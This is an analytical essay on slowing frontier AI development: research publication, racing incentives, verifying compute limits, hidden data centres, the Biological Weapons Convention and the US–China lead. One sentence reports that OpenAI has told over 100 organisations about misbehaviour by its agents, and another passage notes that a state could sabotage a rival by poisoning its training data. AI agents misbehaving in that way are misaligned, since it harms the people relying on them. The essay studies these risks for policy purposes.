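Plan A's total research transparency would let outsiders run almost any experiment that a company's own researchers can run, as an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains. This goes much further than letting rivals see each other's position. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful critics, because they have the expertise to recognise a dangerous practice and a reason to report it.

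The plan's designers also expect publication to reduce the reward for racing. A company spends heavily on a better training method to make a better product than its rivals. If rivals can copy the method at once, the company loses that advantage. Some motives would remain, since researchers enjoy making discoveries and the whole industry would earn more from better systems.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this argument mathematically. In the model, three companies are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A company that speeds up is more likely to win a commercial prize, and bears only a third of the extra risk it creates for the industry. If the companies race, they spend half their compute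 on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

If every company published its findings immediately, each would choose the slower pace even without a rule. None could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a company win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all three together, so they would share the benefits of arriving sooner in the same proportion as the added danger. Each would therefore face the same trade-off as the whole industry when deciding whether to speed up.

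The size of this effect depends on strong assumptions. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, and leaves out the income companies earn from customers in the meantime. The companies slow down only because they believe that delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Gan finds that without that benefit, even companies under a common rule would not slow down. A company that sees little danger, or expects to learn nothing useful about safety by waiting, would have less reason to slow down after publication.

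In practice, publication would also be slower and less complete. In Gan's model, a one-year head start raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. By the same figures, a six-month delay before publication would raise that chance to about 44%, leaving much of the incentive to race in place. Companies could keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could read the published ones without publishing their own.

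Partial publication may therefore do more harm than none. In the earlier example of two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.4, the leader could maintain complete safety. If publishing the leader's methods raises the follower's capability to 1.4 and the race continues, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1. Publication can also bring in new competitors, because anyone with enough money could buy chips and use the published methods. Plan A welcomes new competitors as a way to prevent a monopoly. But in Gan's model, where findings remain private, adding a fourth company raises the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Publication could make the race worse if it lets more companies join without removing the prize for winning.

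### Who else gains from published research

Publication may weaken the incentive to do safety research as well. Suppose that a safety technique costs $10 million to develop and saves each of three companies $4 million by preventing accidents. If one company can keep the technique to itself, it also gains $8 million in sales to customers who want a safer product, for a total of $12 million, so it develops the technique. If it must publish, it gains only the $4 million, and no company will develop the technique alone even though the three together would gain $12 million.

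A subsidy of more than 6 would solve the problem in this example, and Plan A proposes large subsidies for alignment research. It also suggests temporary patents that would let the inventor of a safety technique deploy more capable models than its rivals. These would restore some of the reward for being ahead, but would give it for inventing safety techniques. A law that only requires publication would not by itself provide either remedy.

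Transparency also benefits a trailing country, which keeps its gains if the deal ends. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that total transparency would eliminate most of the value of American companies' trade secrets and give up a large part of the American lead over China. Forethought worries about what would happen if the two countries then resumed racing. In the Plan A scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. If the parties destroyed the data centres built under the deal, they would have to rely on protected reserves, and China would again have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. But China would still know everything the American companies had published, and would probably have caught up in chip technology.

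Published research is much harder to reverse than construction. This is a particular problem for banned methods, because under Plan A companies publish new algorithms before the governments decide which are too dangerous to use. The banned ones accumulate, and a country that broke the deal could start using them all at once. Forethought nevertheless thinks that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance. That comparison depends on the slowdown, because a country that published its methods without one would give up its lead and get much less in return.

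### How much would leak

The Plan A author who estimated the chance of a great future has also estimated how much a covert project would learn under three arrangements. Total research transparency still protects models' weights and some data. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers work in long-term isolation and send out redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, they may send out only an occasional yes-or-no signal.

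| Arrangement | Algorithms and data "defended" | Weights defended | Total progress usable by covert projects | Safety-relevant information reaching the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

The heading of the second column must be a mistake, and the column must show the share that leaks, since otherwise companies would protect their algorithms best by publishing them. The totals confirm this. The author attributes half of all progress to algorithms and data and half to the compute used in training, and a thief gets the results of that compute by stealing the weights. If 67% of the algorithmic half leaks, along with 10% of the other half, the total is 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10 = 38.5%, which matches the published 38% apart from rounding. The same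 method gives 24% and 7% for the other two arrangements. If the 67% were defended, the totals would be 21.5% for full transparency and 43% for algorithmic security.

The estimates favour total transparency once some information is already getting out. Moving from algorithmic security to filtered transparency gives covert projects another 17% of progress and the wider world another 40% of the safety-relevant information. Moving from there to total transparency gives covert projects a further 14% of progress and the world a further 50% of the information. However, these are one person's judgements, and the last few points of leaked progress could matter more than the first if they were enough to make a covert project dangerous.

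The result also depends heavily on where progress comes from. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and get most improvements from larger training runs, which inspectors can monitor. By the same calculation, total transparency would leak about 21% of progress if algorithms and data supplied a fifth of it, and about 56% if they supplied four-fifths. Limiting algorithmic progress thus makes publication safer, and a plan that adopts publication without the limit would probably leak more than the table shows. Without a deal, a rival could also use the published methods openly, in data centres far larger than any it could hide.

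### What to keep from rivals when there are no limits

Publishing training methods is the riskiest of these kinds of openness if nothing limits development. Gan's result suggests that publication can replace a limit only if every serious competitor publishes everything at once and fears the same disaster. A single well-funded group that thinks the danger is negligible could use the shared methods to push ahead. A common ceiling would restrain that group if somebody could enforce it. When one company or country publishes alone, the others can add its discoveries to their own secret ones, so it loses its lead without ending the race. Releasing the weights of advanced models would be riskier still, since users would get the finished system without having to train it. Even Plan A keeps those weights secret.

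Safety findings, accident reports and figures for how much compute a company uses for safety pose much less of this danger, because they seldom help a rival build a more capable system. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and an accident report may describe an ability that others had not thought to look for. Evaluators can remove such details and still publish the finding.

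It is usually safe to give rivals reports of how capable a company's unreleased models are, since the models already on sale reveal much of the same information. These reports are most valuable when companies have agreed to a limit, because each can check that the others are not secretly pulling ahead. If there is no limit, two companies are almost level, and both expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage, sharing is at its most dangerous, and a regulator with the power to intervene should receive the report before competitors do.

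## Limits that cannot be verified

Rivals that agree to slow down each need to know whether the other has done so. A party that believes in a limit may keep it even if nobody can check, but one that sees an advantage in breaking it can do so with little risk of being caught. An unverifiable limit is useless if nobody keeps it, and can do harm if only some parties do, because it slows them while their rivals continue.

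### When cheating pays

Suppose that a party gains g by secretly breaking a limit, that others detect the breach with probability p, and that the penalty costs the cheater L. If the cheater keeps its gain even when caught, breaking the limit has an expected value of g − pL. A party that cares only about its own advantage therefore complies if

pL > g

| Case | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty (L) | Expected penalty (pL) | Gain (g) | Result |
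|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and penalty | 40% | 30 | 12 | 10 | Complies |
| Nobody checks | 0% | 30 | 0 | 10 | Cheats |
| Nothing follows detection | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 | Cheats |
| Weak checks, heavy penalty | 15% | 80 | 12 | 10 | Complies |

Checks and penalties deter cheating only when combined, however strong either one is. A heavier penalty can make up for weak checks, but only if the cheater believes that others would impose it, and a threat of war over a small breach is hard to believe.

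American controls on chip exports to China have suffered from weak checks and uncertain penalties. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The think tank FDD reported in June 2026 that new guidance from the US Commerce Department would let firms that had bought controlled chips without a licence keep running them until further notice. A buyer who expects to keep the chips has little reason to worry about officials tracing them.

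Between rival states, the penalty may simply be the end of the deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm in secret. In each period, secret work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let S be the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and G the value of success compared with the cheater's position after the deal ends. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state complies if

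[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which ends if the other party detects the work or if the work succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side is the expected gain from one more period of secret work. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, the chance of detection must be at least 44%. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the chance of detection must be at least 76%. As AI systems take over more of AI research, a covert project may succeed sooner, and inspections that are good enough now may become inadequate.

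Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. The same reasoning applies to compute. A covert project with 100,000 chips would add little to a country's power under Plan A, where both sides keep building monitored data centres, but it could be decisive if everyone else had dismantled their data centres.

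### How a ban can favour the cheater

An unverifiable ban can do harm because it binds only those who keep their word. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a reckless one, and both promise to stop. The careful developer stops, while the reckless one continues in secret at a reduced speed.

| Cheater's speed, compared with normal | Time needed to erase a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years |
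| 10% | 5 years |
| 25% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |

Without a ban, the careful developer would have kept its lead if both had advanced at the same speed. The harm depends on how much secrecy slows the cheater. A developer that has to hide its chips, recruit discreetly and do without paying customers will progress slowly. But if nobody inspects anything, the cheater can keep working in its ordinary data centres and lie about what it uses them for.

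Whether such a ban is worth the risk depends on how likely the reckless developer is to comply. Suppose that having no ban is worth 20, a ban that both developers obey is worth 30, and a ban that only the careful one obeys is worth 12. The ban is better than no ban only if the reckless developer has more than a 44% chance of complying. Inspections raise that chance. They also reduce the loss if the reckless developer cheats, because the careful one can find out and resume work while it is still ahead.

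Some unverifiable promises carry little of this danger. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments cannot check each other's compliance, but neither would gain much by letting AI make those decisions.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best-known ban without inspections is the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

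The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. It set up Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, in 1973 according to FAS's *Biological Weapons*, though other accounts give 1974. At its peak the whole programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, though some estimates for Biopreparat alone are higher. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and factories, and puts the breach at nearly two decades.

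Western governments knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* discusses a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that Western agencies alleged a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later.

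The full scale emerged only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Another senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992, and the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993. *Nuclear blindness* notes that several years later Western experts had still not been able to visit the military facilities. For most of this time the chance of detection was low, and when suspicion was strong, as after Sverdlovsk, no serious penalty followed.

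The case shows how large a covert project can become when nobody is allowed to inspect it. It is weaker evidence that the convention backfired. The United States had given up its programme more than two years before the convention, so the convention did not cause the Americans to disarm while the Soviet Union cheated. The Soviet Union had also worked on biological weapons for decades before signing and might have expanded its programme anyway.

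Another possible explanation for the breach is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. An American disinformation campaign had suggested that the United States kept a secret programme, and without inspections the Soviet Union could not check. But Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the campaign did not influence the decision, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

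The convention also did some good. It put a stop to open programmes, and it now has 189 member states. It forced the Soviet Union to pay for an elaborate disguise, and it gave other governments grounds to object once defectors revealed the cheating. That cheating did not overturn the military balance, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A country that secretly built superintelligence, however, might gain an advantage that nothing else could offset, and 17 years would be far too long to wait for a defector to reveal it.

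### What inspections give away

Inspections are the obvious remedy, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments often refuse them because inspectors learn more than whether a country is cheating. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two sides cannot reach an agreement that both will keep. If inspections revealed nothing of value except whether a country was cheating, the two sides could monitor each other as closely as necessary and reach an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat.

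Iraq is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow it. The inspectors never obtained enough evidence to reassure other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. A refusal to accept inspectors can look like proof of cheating when it has another cause.

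Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in a few cases where these revealed little else. Domestic politics also affected many of these negotiations, so the conflict between inspection and secrecy does not explain every failure.

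For AI, how severe this conflict is depends on the limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production happens in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, whereas weapons work could happen at many military bases, so checking for it would expose far more. A cap on compute resembles the ban on production, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without reading anyone's code. A ban on particular research methods is more like the ban on weapons work, because inspectors may have to read code, plans and internal messages.

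Plan A makes companies publish their methods, which makes verification less risky because inspectors cannot steal what is already public. But inspectors could still steal model weights, or learn about military uses of AI and weak points in a data centre's security.

### Limits that everyone keeps

Governments can avoid the difficulty of verification by agreeing only to limits that nobody wants to break. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance with treaties may be a poor measure of their success. Other scholars had observed that states usually keep their agreements and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that many agreements require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as the size of the change it requires, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement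 because states gain more by cheating on them.

The deterrence condition leads to the same conclusion. If the expected penalty is 12, everyone will keep a limit when breaking it would gain them only 2. If a tighter limit raises that gain to 20, compliance will collapse under the same checks and penalties. Full compliance with a voluntary AI accord may therefore mean only that the accord requires little.

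A shallow limit can still be worth adopting if it gives inspectors practice or lets the parties develop ways to verify a stricter one. But perfect compliance with it is not evidence that the same arrangements could support a halt to training.

### Checking known data centres

Compute is easier to monitor than most parts of AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have large amounts. The paper lists what governments could verify now or soon, including where compute is and how much of it goes to training.

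Checking what those chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI agreements states could verify under four pessimistic assumptions. The assumptions are that developers could spread training across many small data centres at little cost, that better methods would rapidly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to regulate even those uses in detail.

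| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

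Most slowdown plans depend on regulating computation in data centres. Harack and colleagues think compliance could become verifiable within a few years. Governments would install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to check computations without revealing secrets.

Such a system would need to check only a sample of a data centre's computations. If it reran a random 0.1% of them, an operator who falsified 1,000 computations would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. Inspectors could also restrict the flow of data between racks of chips, because training usually requires much more data to move between them than inference does. Sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights would take about a day at 10 megabytes a second. A determined cheater could use training methods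 that exchange less data, so inspectors would probably need to combine several such checks.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for this technology. Under its proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, see how the companies use their compute, and question employees. AI systems would help them search the records. Inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on AI research without supervision. The article claims this could be enough for "many years of delay".

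The two proposals differ mainly in how much secrecy they are designed to preserve. Harack and colleagues want a system that even intelligence agencies could accept, which takes time to build. Whole-lab inspection could start sooner because it lets inspectors see almost everything.

An article in AI Frontiers answers the objection that inspections would expose trade secrets by arguing that rivals can already steal most of them through hacking, bribery or employees who change jobs. That may be true of training methods, but it does not address Coe and Vaynman's worry about security. The article also suggests that if one country refused inspections, the other could slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips. Inspectors who had read a company's code and walked through its data centres would know how to do that. Governments might accept this risk if they feared an uncontrolled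 race more, or if both had similar access and could retaliate.

### Finding hidden ones

Inspectors inside known companies cannot see undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers finding these sites the part of verification most likely to fail as AI needs less compute. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At a site with 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

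Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records make chips easier to track because few companies make advanced ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how governments should respond when they find a violation, so their analysis covers only the detection side of the deterrence condition.

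The Plan A team expects a government search to do much better. One member's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 0.1% and 1.4%. The estimate assumes that China starts preparing a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan well but never obtains unambiguous evidence of the diversion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's search would miss 1.5% of chips, which is slightly above the top of that range. The team thinks an American covert project could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied that case less closely.

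Half a percent of 20.2 million chips is about 100,000, a tenth of the number that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for from public sources. Governments would also have confidential sales records, intelligence agencies and informers, so they could plausibly account for more chips, but nobody has tested whether they could leave only 100,000 unaccounted for.

Another member of the team estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project would overtake the deal in the first ten years, or come close enough to force the other parties to respond, and considers this a smaller danger than the deal breaking down. That estimate assumes Plan A's inspections are in place. Under a partial plan with the same limits but no inspectors, a cheater would have no reason to stop at 0.5%.

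If a plan also bans research, verifying limits on compute is not enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations. It ranks them by informally weighing costs and benefits, so the ranking can help decide which to try first, but it is not evidence that they work.

### Short pauses and long ones

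Imperfect verification is probably enough for a pause of a year or two. A covert project working at 10% of normal speed would make less than three months of normal progress in two years, which would not erase a six-month lead. Large data centres are easy to find, and people could inspect them in person while engineers developed better monitoring devices. The main exception is a pause that begins when AI systems are already close to automating AI research, because a covert project might then need only a small advance to set off an intelligence explosion. A member of the Plan A team has said that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began that late.

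Without inspectors, even a one-year pause is risky, because a rival could continue at close to full speed in its ordinary data centres. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for six weeks on trust and keep its lead, since a cheater would gain six weeks at most, but in a year a cheater could overtake it.

A pause of ten years or more is much harder to verify. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting the largest of these sites, unless it was well hidden, but almost no chance of spotting the smallest. Slower algorithmic progress would delay this, and hidden chips would wear out, but inspectors would still have to find smaller and smaller sites.

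If the 20% risk over ten years were the same every year, it would be about 4% over two years and 49% over 30. The real risk would probably start lower and rise as a covert project improved its methods. The team puts the chance of breakdown at 50%. If breakdown is independent of this risk, there is a 60% chance that at least one happens within ten years. That is just below the 67% at which the crude slowdown in the earlier example became worse than no plan, so a cruder ten-year limit with the same risks would have little margin. Plan A could tolerate a higher chance of failure, because it would achieve more if it held and some of the breakdowns would be partial.

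Governments that want a long pause could therefore agree to a short one first and extend it only while inspectors can still find sites large enough to be dangerous. Each extension would also need a penalty that the parties expect one another to impose, because better detection helps little if a government can keep violating the pause after being caught.

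## Slowing down without rivals

A company or country can slow down without an agreement with its rivals. There is then no deal to verify, but the rivals can catch up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause for that reason on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Three premises

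Bessent's remark condenses an argument with three premises:

1. Rivals carry on at or near their usual speed.
2. The slowdown lasts long enough for them to overtake.
3. They are less careful than the developer that slowed down, or would use powerful AI for worse ends.

If all three hold, the slowdown may backfire, because worse actors develop dangerous capabilities first, perhaps hardly later than the leader would have. If either of the first two fails, the leader gives up some of its lead but stays ahead and gains time for safety work.

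The third premise is strongest as a claim about how governments would use AI. Anthropic counts the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats, because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do that work instead. The premise is less secure as a claim about accidents. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, reports that OpenAI, one of the American leaders, has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

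A single company has to think about rivals at home as well. Suppose its next model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the company stops, there is an 80% chance that a rival builds a similar model, with a 12% chance of disaster. Stopping then reduces the risk slightly, to 9.6%. If the rival is more reckless and its model has a 20% chance of disaster, stopping raises the risk to 16%. Here, only the first such model is treated as dangerous. If the rival would build its model anyway and that model is dangerous too, continuing adds the company's risk to the rival's, and stopping looks better.

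One company's decision can also change what the others do. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to work on capabilities at a leading company. Irving argues that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop, and that this outweighs losing the lead once the danger is great enough. Mowshowitz did not yet agree in August, but he was much less confident about this than he had been two weeks earlier.

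Amodei relies on a milder version of the same idea, a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The effect is stronger when the company with the practice is in the lead, so a company that falls behind loses influence as well as customers. OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access after Anthropic had done so. But that is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and OpenAI's temporary pauses followed its own security failures.

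### How fast a lead shrinks

Let the leader's normal speed be 1, and measure its lead in months of progress at that speed. If the leader slows to speed s while the rival moves at speed r, then over T months the lead falls by

(r − s) × T

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and stops completely for six. If the rival continues at its normal speed, which is the same as the leader's, the lead shrinks to two months. If the rival drops to half speed, the lead shrinks to five.

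| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Length of slowdown | Lead left, from eight months | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | None; rival 4 months ahead | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 2 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 8 months | Never |

A year at half speed uses up as much of the lead as a six-month stop. The slowdown may be more useful, because safety researchers get longer to work and can study newer models as they appear.

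A lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to work on safeguards instead of rushing on. For example, a developer that reaches dangerous capability eight months before its rival could spend six of those months on safeguards and keep two in reserve in case the rival is faster than expected.

The size of the reserve should depend on how close AI is to automating AI research, because the formula assumes steady speeds. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expects that after full automation, an improvement that used to take three to six months would take a day at most. If the leader waited just short of full automation and a rival reached it, the rival could make up two months within a day. So the leader would need to know how close its rivals are, and couldn't safely let its lead shrink to zero.

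### Estimates of China's position

On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a gap of one to two years.

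The Chinese company Moonshot, by contrast, claimed that its Kimi K3 model, released in July, performed about as well as the best models available from American companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire responded by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

The choice of estimate decides whether a six-month stop would give away first place:

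| American lead at the start | Left if China keeps its speed | Left if China falls to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's minimum) | None; China 2 months ahead | 1 month |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 1 month | 4 months |
| 9 months (Ahmed's upper figure) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 14 months (Epoch AI's maximum) | 8 months | 11 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The gap of one to two years comes from a strategy for the next decade, whereas Epoch AI compares existing models. Published comparisons also tend to omit unreleased models. When Anthropic pauses the general release of new models, the gap between the products on sale may narrow even though Anthropic's actual lead has not shrunk. A government planning a slowdown would therefore want figures for unreleased models, which embedded evaluators could supply for American companies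 but not for Chinese ones.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think planners should instead ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. Domestic chips, talent and data supply one part. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, purchased training environments, help from American models in doing research, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

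### Whether an American slowdown slows China

If much of China's progress comes from the United States, an American slowdown also slows China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that China would then have less capable American models to distil, and worse models and methods to steal.

The lead formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share h of China's progress is homegrown and the rest rises and falls with American speed. China's speed is then r = h + (1 − h)s, and the lead falls by

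h × (1 − s) × T

If half of China's progress is homegrown, a six-month stop shortens the lead by three months. The loss is 4.8 months if 80% is homegrown and 1.8 months if 30% is. In this model, the lead shrinks unless none of China's progress is homegrown, but it shrinks more slowly than in Bessent's argument.

The formula makes a short slowdown look better than it would be, because it assumes that Chinese developers would be affected immediately. A developer seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to learn from, so its speed might hardly change during a six-month stop. As it caught up, it would have less left to copy, and distillation alone would be unlikely to take it past the model it was copying. Dependence on American models would therefore do little to keep the lead from shrinking in the first few months, but more to keep China from overtaking later.

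Evidence published in 2026 shows that distillation is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly.

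In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model with plans written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An American halt would not have stopped that work, because GPT-4o had been on sale for well over a year.

Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure that would settle h, and the documents show how developers use distillation but not what they would achieve without it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies'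 breakthroughs.

Compute offers an indirect test. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the company's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the Chinese company had no other help, its research would move at about 53% of the American company's speed, and it would fall almost six months further behind each year. After three years it would have fallen 17 months further behind, which is more than the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

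If Parrack's estimate is roughly right for the whole period, something must have helped Chinese developers keep up. American models and methods may have helped, and so may efficient use of compute. In an article on companies with little compute, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that companies with little compute can compete by using it more efficiently. Chinese developers would still have that advantage if the United States slowed down. The compute comparison therefore supports the view that China depends on the United States, but cannot show how much.

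The United States could also cut off distillation without slowing down. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and be comparatively easy to fix. Cutting it off would lengthen the American lead, but more of China's remaining progress would then be its own, so a later American slowdown would do less to hold China back. Better security has a similar effect. Parrack argues that a lead is an illusion while China could steal the model weights, and that slower development gives companies time to protect them.

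### Four ways to slow American companies

A law that applied to every American company would leave only foreign rivals. Lifland and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, drew up four options in about a week in August 2026. They call the options tentative and less thoroughly worked out than Plan A.

| Option | What companies must do | How auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones | For example, confirm that all compute is serving outside customers |
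| Compute shares | Spend at least 70% of compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety work | Track compute from inside the company, read the published work and test new models |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training about nine months ago for AI research | Establish when training ended and which models do research |
| Maximum risk | Stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month | Have independent assessors judge each company's evidence |

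They would generally start with the simplest option and move to harder ones, choosing compute shares or older models but not both. The halt is a stopgap that the government could drop once another option was ready, or skip if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

The rule on compute shares leaves 5% for private research. Auditors check that the company publishes all code and results from the 25% share, with limited exceptions, so they do not have to decide whether a project counts as safety research, which is often unclear. A company has little reason to hide capabilities work in that share, since its rivals could read it. The government would measure how fast models were improving, partly with private tests that companies could not train for, and adjust the percentages.

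Parrack's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, research speed rises with about the square root of compute. A company that had to cut private research from half its compute to 5% would keep about 32% of its research speed. If it led by eight months, a rival at full speed would catch up in about a year. Companies that must devote 70% of their compute to customers would also have more answers to sell, and some of the buyers may be distillers. The rule would work better with stricter checks on who the customers are.

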